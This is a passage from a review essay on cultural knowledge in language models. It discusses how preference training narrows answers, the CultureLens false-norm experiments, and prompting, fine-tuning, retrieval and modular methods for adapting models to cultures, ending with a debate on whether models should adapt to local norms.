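or 52% of the time. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that hides the minority. Whether this pressure has shaped any actual model is hard to establish, because developers look at many scores besides these.

A lack of correct answers can't explain the main deficit either. The average rating of a behaviour in a society is a single number, however much people disagree, and models asked to estimate it still did badly. Measures that compare whole distributions of answers have been available since at least 2023. Measuring accuracy gives developers little reason to fix the problem and makes progress difficult to see.

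### Training on human preferences

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through further training in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This could narrow the range of answers even if the raters are a perfect sample of the public. In the standard version of the method, training raises a reward, learned from the comparisons, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The best solution for the model is:

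**new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)**

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward usually comes from a formula in which the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose a model gives "gambling is fine" a probability of 60% and "gambling is wrong" 40%, and raters split the same way. The difference in reward is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.2, the odds of "fine" rise from 1.5 to about 11.4, and the probability rises from 60% to 92%. With β at 0.1 it reaches 99%. A modest majority among the raters thus becomes near-certainty in the model, and if most raters are American, it is an American majority.

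The calculation shows that narrowing is possible, but not that it accounts for the cultural deficit. To measure the effect, researchers would ask the same models questions about many societies before and after preference training. The nearest comparison is Yu and colleagues' study of base and instruct models, which gave mixed results on whether instruct training makes the moral foundations more or less distinct. That study measured internal representations in English rather than the variety of answers, and instruct training involves more than preference training. Liu and colleagues treat preference training mainly as an opportunity. They cite work in which it improved models' reasoning and safety in several languages, and they name the shortage of culturally diverse preference data as the likely obstacle.

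GPT-2, a 2019 model with no preference training, already made societies look too alike on the topics in the World Values Survey. This is evidence against preference training as the main reason models do so.

The other is statistical. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should give similar estimates for all of them, since bold guesses would mostly be wrong. If estimates have a correlation *r* with the truth, the ones with the smallest squared error satisfy:

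**spread of the estimates ÷ real spread = *r***

In the 90-society study, the models' average correlations were between 0.23 and 0.33, so on this reasoning their compression should have been about the same, but it was between 0.43 and 0.49. The models understated the differences between societies compared with the survey, but by less than their weak correlations would justify. The comparison is rough because these figures are averages over 150 scenarios. Still, lack of knowledge alone would be enough to produce the narrow spread, without a separate cause that flattens the answers.

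Preference training may well have more influence on what models write in their own voice. Wu and Piper's survey is some evidence for this. Respondents preferred GPT-4o's story morals to human-written ones, and training on such preferences would reward the same broadly acceptable lesson in every language.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A wrong answer may mean that a model never learned a norm, or that it learned the norm and did not use it. *The Culture Within*, published in October 2026, tries to separate the two with a benchmark called CultureLens. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and draw on the Cultural Atlas, the etiquette site behind NormAd. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted norms from the site and built a scenario around each one. In the first example, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should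 do with it. The scenario comes with several pieces of information that the researchers can add or leave out:

- the country, here Indonesia
- the documented norm, that people don't open gifts immediately
- a false norm, that they do
- in about 38% of scenarios, a relevant value, such as avoiding offence

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Each model either chose between two actions or wrote advice freely. Two other language models judged whether the written advice matched the documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. The table gives the percentage of written answers that matched:

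| Information supplied | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Documented norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and documented norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the models were told the country and only had to choose between two actions, they were right 76% to 87% of the time, well above their scores for written advice. This difference may not all be knowledge that the models have but fail to use, because they were also right 70% to 78% of the time with no country named. Common sense or an English-speaking default was often enough to pick the documented action.

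The false norm had a large effect. Even in cases where Llama gave the right advice from the country alone, it did so only 25.5% of the time once the prompt included a false norm. To find out why, the researchers intervened inside the models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier words in the prompt, and the researchers blocked attention to the words of the false norm. They then compared cases in which the model had given the right advice from the country alone with cases in which it had not:

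| Matching answers when the prompt contains a false norm (%) | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Right from country alone, norm left in place | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Right from country alone, norm blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Wrong from country alone, norm left in place | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Wrong from country alone, norm blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

*The Culture Within* concludes that the false norm overrides the model's knowledge without erasing it. This is reasonable, but the experiment adds less than it seems to, because blocking every route from the sentence stating the norm to the answer is nearly the same as deleting the sentence. Across all cases, Llama's answers matched 58.0% of the time with those routes blocked and 58.8% of the time when the prompt never contained the norm. The results mostly confirm that a model can still give its earlier answer when the norm can't influence it.

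The override happens mostly in a few layers. Blocking attention in only four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers produced 86%. The models process true and false norms at the same depth, and they seem to do little to check either against their stored knowledge of the country. Qwen's advice also depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. It was right 48% of the time when the norm appeared as a plain statement, 5% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and 91% when the user added that they doubted it.

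The researchers then trained the models on suitable advice for 67 of the countries, with only the country named in the prompt. On new scenarios from those countries, the share of matching answers rose by 11.8 points for Llama, 10.0 for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen. On eight countries left out of training, it rose by 6.8, 8.0 and 3.6 points. The training contained no facts about those eight countries, so more than half of the improvement probably came from using existing knowledge better, or from learning what kind of advice the judges accepted. Learning the customs of neighbouring countries may have helped too. But no version of any model reached 79% with only the country named, which suggests that much of the knowledge is missing.

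This training also made the models more likely to accept a false norm as true. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the share of right answers in such cases to between 85% and 93%, including for the unseen countries, but lowered it by 5 to 7 percentage points when the stated norm was true. *The Culture Within* warns that a model trained this way may also contradict people who correctly describe a custom of their own community.

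These results apply to norms already written down in English on a public website, the kind a model is most likely to have seen. They show little about the unwritten rules that models seem to handle worst. The prompts were all in English, and the three models are much smaller than the leading ones. A model is also not always wrong to follow a norm the user states, since a user who writes that people in Indonesia open gifts at once may be describing the family they are about to visit.

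The 90-society study offers some indirect evidence that larger models lack some knowledge of which societies are stricter. Translating the prompts into local languages doubled the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates across societies, but raised the four models' cross-cultural correlations only slightly. How far apart a model places societies evidently depends on the prompt, but a better prompt hardly improves its judgment of which are stricter.

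### Whether the field is still immature

Liu and colleagues surveyed 127 publications and found two main gaps. Most recent resources on norms and morals are in English and reflect a single culture, with little coverage beyond Western, Chinese and Indian societies. And most cultural resources, across all topics, are test sets, so researchers can show that a model fails but have little data for training a better one. The survey also describes methods for adapting models to cultures as at an early stage. No one had built a single benchmark that covered all elements of culture, or measured whether an adapted model could only explain a custom when asked or would also behave appropriately without being asked.

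Work from 2025 and 2026 has made part of this description out of date. In a review of more than 300 papers, Pawar and colleagues list text collections that developers have built for particular languages and countries, including Basque, Thai, Persian and Ethiopian languages. The 90-society survey gives researchers a broad human standard for everyday norms, and the team that tested models against it registered its predictions in advance. In 2024 Adilazuarda and colleagues had found no study of culture that examined a model's internals. *The Culture Within* does this and cites several other studies that trace cultural information to particular neurons and internal features.

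The research has other weaknesses. *ExCAM* (2026), which proposes new measures of cultural awareness, repeats the criticism that many datasets do not define culture. Its own instructions tell annotators to use demographic proxies to recognise cultural content, but also treat it as an error to assume that everyone in a culture shares the same beliefs. Pawar and colleagues find that most studies still examine cultures one at a time rather than analysing how they differ. Two of the main tests of everyday customs depend on the same website. Two similar studies of the World Values Survey found very different correlations for the same Llama model.

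The explanations and the training data are still immature, though the best measurements no longer are. No study has yet compared the proposed causes on the same models and norms. Training data is so scarce that researchers have to generate it. For its fine-tuning, *The Culture Within* used reference answers that DeepSeek wrote for 5,984 scenarios, all based on one Australian website's descriptions of 67 countries.

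## Methods for adding cultural knowledge to models

In *The Culture Within*, three models gave better advice when the prompt named a country, and much better advice when it also stated the local norm. Neither step changed the models themselves. Researchers have tried four methods of getting more cultural knowledge into a model's answers:

- cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as, or about, people of a named society
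- fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's parameters, here on survey answers, dialogues or collected customs
- retrieval, in which a program looks up statements about a society and adds them to the prompt
- combining a general model with smaller models trained on text from particular communities

### Naming a country

The Inglehart–Welzel map places societies by their answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map for 107 countries and territories from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They used principal component analysis to reduce the answers to two components, and rescaled these to get the coordinates:

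**x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38**

**y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01**

A higher x means more emphasis on self-expression, such as tolerance of diversity, and a higher y means more secular values.

The researchers put the same ten questions to five OpenAI models in English, telling each model that it was "an average human being" or one of nine similar descriptions. A model's average answers give it a point on the map. Its error for a country is

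**distance = √((model's x − country's x)² + (model's y − country's y)²)**

A model that is 1.2 too high on x and 0.9 too high on y is at a distance of 1.5. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). The other models also leaned towards self-expression values, and their answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

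Tao and colleagues then told each model that it was an average human being born and living in Thailand, for example, and did the same for every other country.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
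| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column counts any improvement, however small. GPT-3 improved for four countries in five, but its average error hardly fell. GPT-4o improved for fewer countries but by much more. For example, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

Prompting GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country made some of its answers much worse. Its distance from the country's real answers rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. Its default answers were already close to both countries, which left little room for improvement but doesn't explain such large errors. When prompted to answer as a Finn, GPT-4o was about as far from real Finns as its default answers were from the average country. The distance also rose for Taiwan, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default answers were not close to Taiwan's.

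The average improvement is hard to interpret without comparing it with that of a model that gives the world average for every country. The models' default answers lie towards one edge of the map, so the world average would also be closer to most countries. It could not be as close to Jordan, which is at the opposite edge, as GPT-4o's answers were, so GPT-4o evidently has some country-specific knowledge. The map also reduces ten answers to two numbers, which account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers. A model can therefore match Jordan's position with a combination of answers that few Jordanians would give.

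### Reasoning like an anthropologist

A prompt can describe a person in more detail than a nationality. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, took 303 Egyptians from the WVS and matched them with 303 Americans of the same age, sex, class, education and marital status. They told models to answer 30 questions as each of these people, then compared the answers with what the person had really said. For questions with ordered options,

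**score = 1 − (steps between the model's answer and the person's ÷ (number of options − 1))**

A model that is one step off on a question with four options scores 0.67. The researchers left out cases in which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, so a model could not score well just by giving answers common to both countries.

A method called anthropological prompting tells the model to reason before answering, taking into account the person's background and experience and both insider and outsider views of a culture. On the Egyptian survey, it raised GPT-3.5's score from 48.3% to 51.0%. The gain was larger for groups that the model had represented poorly, which made its accuracy more even across social classes and education levels.

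The improvement is small. With ordinary English prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 66.0% for the Americans and 47.1% for the Egyptians, so 2.7 points closes about a seventh of the gap. The ordinary prompt also asked for an answer with no reasoning, so the gain may come from reasoning in general rather than from anthropology. A fairer comparison would simply tell the model to think before answering. (The MET prompt, too, did little good without added training.)

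### Naming a nationality or changing the language

AlKhamissi and colleagues got a similar gain from GPT-3.5 by asking the questions in Arabic, which raised its score for the Egyptians from 47.1% to 50.2%. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the two approaches on a larger scale in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). They put 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for 11 countries with 11 different main languages. First-language speakers corrected the translations. The researchers then measured how well the models' answers tracked differences between the countries, on Hofstede's six dimensions and on the 23 WVS questions where answers varied enough to compare:

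| Prompt | Average correlation, Hofstede's dimensions | Average correlation, WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answer as a person of the named nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, answer as a person of the named nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt's language moved the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but less often in the right direction. Doing both worked less well than naming the nationality in English. With only 11 countries, the correlation for any single question is unreliable, but the three prompts ranked in the same order for both surveys and for nearly every model.

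The models still kept much of their default outlook when they answered as someone else. The next table shows how answers given in English under a named nationality correlate with real answers from that country and from Germany. The correlations are calculated across questions, so they show whether the overall pattern of values is right.

| Nationality in the prompt | Correlation with people in that country | Correlation with Germans |
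|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brazilian | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Indian | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Iranian | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| German | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When the models were told to answer as an Indian, their answers were far closer to those of Germans than to those of Indians. Of the five non-Western nationalities in the table, only Egyptian produced answers closer to those of the named country than to Germany's. Even when the prompt named a nationality, the models' answers varied too little across countries on the most divisive subjects. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the ratio of the standard deviation across countries to the average was 0.59 in the survey. For the models, it was 0.10 when only the language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the nationality.

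Prompting can also bring in stereotypes. When Gemini was asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. A Llama model answering as a Russian began several replies with "Comrade". Such replies were occasional. A benchmark that records only the number on the survey scale will miss them, because a stereotyped reply can still include an accurate number.

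Prompts have less predictable effects outside surveys. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, models judged the same signs of depression to be more severe when prompted in English than in Chinese. Naming a culture also seemed to change their judgements, but the effect appeared to depend on the model.

### Training on survey answers

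If a model lacks the knowledge, no prompt that only names a country can supply it. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, therefore trained models on survey answers. They defined nine cultures by language and used one or two countries for each, so that Jordan and Iraq stood for Arabic culture and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose 50 WVS questions and record each culture's average answer.
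2. Have GPT-4 reword each question, and keep five versions whose embeddings are close enough to the original's (a cosine above 0.8).
3. Replace some words with synonyms to make two variants of each version, which gives 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions with the same answers.
4. Fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the original and generated questions, either for one culture or for all nine together.

Training a model this way cost about $6. The generated questions vary in wording but add no information about the culture, and the wording is sometimes wrong. For example, a question about making one's parents proud became one about bringing "vanity to my parents", which the researchers present as equivalent. However, they report that in a check with 50 people, the generated questions kept the original meaning.

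Nearly all the tests involved classifying text, for example as hate speech, threats or spam. Across 59 public test sets in the nine languages, plus a writing task, the trained models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and roughly matched GPT-4. This is evidence that the training carries over to new tasks, but spotting spam in Turkish requires little knowledge of Turkish values. A useful control would be training on the same questions with the cultures' answers swapped. If the scores rose as much, the improvement would not come from cultural knowledge. The tests also cover only the cultures in the training data, so they don't show whether the method helps with others.

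Li, Sitaram and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities on tests of mathematics and reasoning. But a model can keep these abilities and still get worse at representing another society. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Llama 2 with AceGPT, a version trained further on Arabic and English text. AceGPT scored higher than Llama 2 for Egyptians with Arabic prompts (49.5% compared with 44.7%) but lower for Americans with English prompts (54.6% compared with 63.9%), so the loss was almost twice the gain. Ramezani and Xu had found a similar trade-off when they trained GPT-2 on surveys.

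*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training models on WVS answers alone could also make cultures look more alike and interfere with the models' factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia text or the etiquette stories from NormAd made the cultures more distinct, and the stories helped most. No combination of training data was best for all three of cultural distinctiveness, task performance and factual knowledge.

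The uniformity could come from training on only the most common answer in each country. For example, most French adults and most Indonesians call extramarital affairs morally unacceptable, so a model trained this way would learn the same thing about both countries, even though the shares who hold that view differ by 39 percentage points.

### Training on dialogues and customs

A survey answer is a number or a short phrase, while users mostly want advice or conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that conversational data are more promising for changing how models behave. CulturePark produces such data by having language models play people from different cultures who talk to each other. The conversations start from Pew and WVS material, as Pawar and colleagues explain. This material records what people said, but the models generate the rest of the conversation. If the model playing a Jordanian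 reproduces stereotypes about Jordanians, its lines will pass them on to the model trained on the conversation.

CultureBank is built from TikTok and Reddit comments, so training on it can teach a model customs that surveys don't cover, such as how much to tip. But a tourist's complaint about a country can end up in the dataset as a statement about how people there behave. Merging similar comments removes repetition but does not correct a mistake that many visitors share.

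Researchers have to test models on societies left out of training to find out whether the training teaches more than particular customs. *The Culture Within* did this with eight countries, and more than half of the improvement carried over to them, although the test questions came from the same website as the training data and had the same format. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model on generated data and tests it on a different kind of material, by having it answer World Values Survey (WVS) questions as particular respondents. That is a better test of transfer, but the paper singles out one category of questions as most relevant, and that category is the closest to its training data, where success is most likely.

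### Looking up norms when a question arrives

Retrieval adds cultural knowledge without changing the model's parameters. A program searches a collection for statements relevant to the user's question and puts them in the prompt, as in the system of Friedrich and colleagues. If someone asked about a dinner in Cairo, the prompt would include the statement that guests there leave a little food on the plate. An editor can correct a false statement in the collection without retraining the model, and users can see where the advice came from.

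The program can also look up survey data. *Self-Alignment* (2024) puts example answers from the World Values Survey (WVS) in the prompt before asking a new question, and does this in 13 languages that it pairs with countries. Li, Sitaram and colleagues also compared their trained models with a version that searched Wikipedia for information on each culture. A general article on a culture may not cover the norm in question, so this comparison probably understates how much a good collection of norms could help.

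*The Culture Within* supplied true and false norms to its models, and its results make it possible to estimate how accurate retrieval has to be. If the program finds the true norm in a share *q* of cases and a false one otherwise, then

**share of right advice = q × (share right with the true norm) + (1 − q) × (share right with a false norm)**

For the Llama model, these shares were 92.6% and 17.6%, while naming the country without any norm gave 58.2%. Retrieval therefore helps only if

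**q > (58.2 − 17.6) ÷ (92.6 − 17.6) = 0.54**

The threshold is 0.61 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. A real program would also return norms that are true but irrelevant, which should do less damage than false ones. Still, a collection that is wrong about a country 40% of the time could make two of these three models slightly worse than they would be with no collection.

Retrieval helps only with societies whose norms are in the collection, but it can cover a new one as soon as someone adds its norms. Even when retrieval finds the right norm, the model may misapply it, as models sometimes did in the NormAd tests.

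### Combining models from different communities

Feng and colleagues' Modular Pluralism has a general model work with several smaller ones, each trained on a particular community's text. One way to use such a group is to send each question to the model for the user's community. Another is to let every community's model comment and have the general model summarise the comments. The models can also produce a forecast of public opinion together:

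**share giving an answer = Σ (community's share of the population × probability from its model)**

Suppose 40% of a country's people live in rural areas and 60% in cities. If the rural model gives "gambling is unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 and the urban model gives it 0.3, the forecast for the country is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. A single model trained on the whole country's text might reach the same number, but it would not show that rural and urban people disagree.

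The general model keeps its other abilities because no one retrains it. Adding a community means training one more small model, which takes less computation than retraining the whole system but requires enough text from that community. The groups that most need better coverage often have the least text. A community with no model of its own is missing from the forecast and the summary, and a model trained on text from a few vocal members can misrepresent the rest of their group. Someone also has to decide where one community ends and the next begins, which is also a problem when countries are used to stand for cultures.

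### Gains in one place and losses in another

Recent work on models' internals has found trade-offs that better prompts or larger datasets may not remove. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that as models' answers became more accurate for a particular culture, they also became less varied. In the same paper, steering adapted answers to a culture, and the steering directions worked across languages and tasks. This transfer is a good sign that models store some cultural information in a general form. But if every steered answer about Korea mentions the same few things, the answers will be clichéd even though they are accurate.

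*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map and identifies entanglement as a key constraint, because steering one of two entangled values also shifts the other. If secular values and self-expression were entangled, for example, a developer would have trouble making a model represent a society with secular values but little emphasis on self-expression.

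None of these studies tests all four methods on the same questions. *CultureLLM* comes closest, with fine-tuning, retrieval and a short prompt naming the language, but it mostly tests text classification. For a named country, putting the correct norm in the prompt produces the largest measured gain, but someone must already have found that norm. Naming the country takes almost no effort and usually helps, although the results for Finland and Taiwan show that its effect needs to be checked for each country.

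### Whether to adapt at all

Researchers also disagree about what an adapted model should do. Tao and colleagues want people to be able to get answers that fit their own society. Their best argument is that an unadapted model is not neutral. GPT-4o's default answers are close to Finland's and far from Jordan's, so a Jordanian who uses it to draft messages may express more Finnish values than she intends. This could make her seem out of touch at work and, over time, influence her own opinions. She can't avoid this by writing in Arabic if her job requires English.

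This argument supports adapting to the user, but the methods above mostly adapt to a country. A model that assumes every Indonesian condemns gambling will be wrong about some of them. A model could instead present several views, much as Value Kaleidoscope lists the values on each side of a decision. An answer could state that most Indonesians disapprove of gambling while about one in ten do not, and give the reasons on each side. The user can then recognise her own view without the model having to infer it. But a list is little use when the system has to act, because a program that plans an office party in Jakarta must decide whether to include a poker table.

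Others want models to apply some standards everywhere, because a local norm may harm the person asking. The WVS includes a question on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her husband was right to hit her should get the same answer in every country, however many of her neighbours would excuse him. Talat and colleagues' objection to averaging opinions applies here too, since wide support for a prejudice doesn't justify it. *CultureLLM* shows how easily adaptation can violate such standards. In one of its examples, the Arabic model learns to answer "Strongly agree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women. That might accurately describe average opinion in Jordan and Iraq, but the model gives it as its own view.

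One objection to fixed standards is that someone has to choose them, and companies in a few countries build most of the leading models. A long list of universal standards would in effect restore the Western default. The case for fixed standards is therefore much stronger for violence and the denial of basic rights than for gambling or table manners, where adapting to local norms rarely hurts anyone.

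When a user only wants to know what people in a society think, all three positions call for an accurate report, so they differ mainly when the user wants advice. Suppose a gay man in Nigeria asks whether to tell his parents that he is gay. A model that adapted its judgement to local opinion would tell him that homosexuality is wrong, and a model with fixed standards would not. But the second model would still need accurate information about how widely Nigerians condemn homosexuality, because what he risks by telling his parents depends on it.
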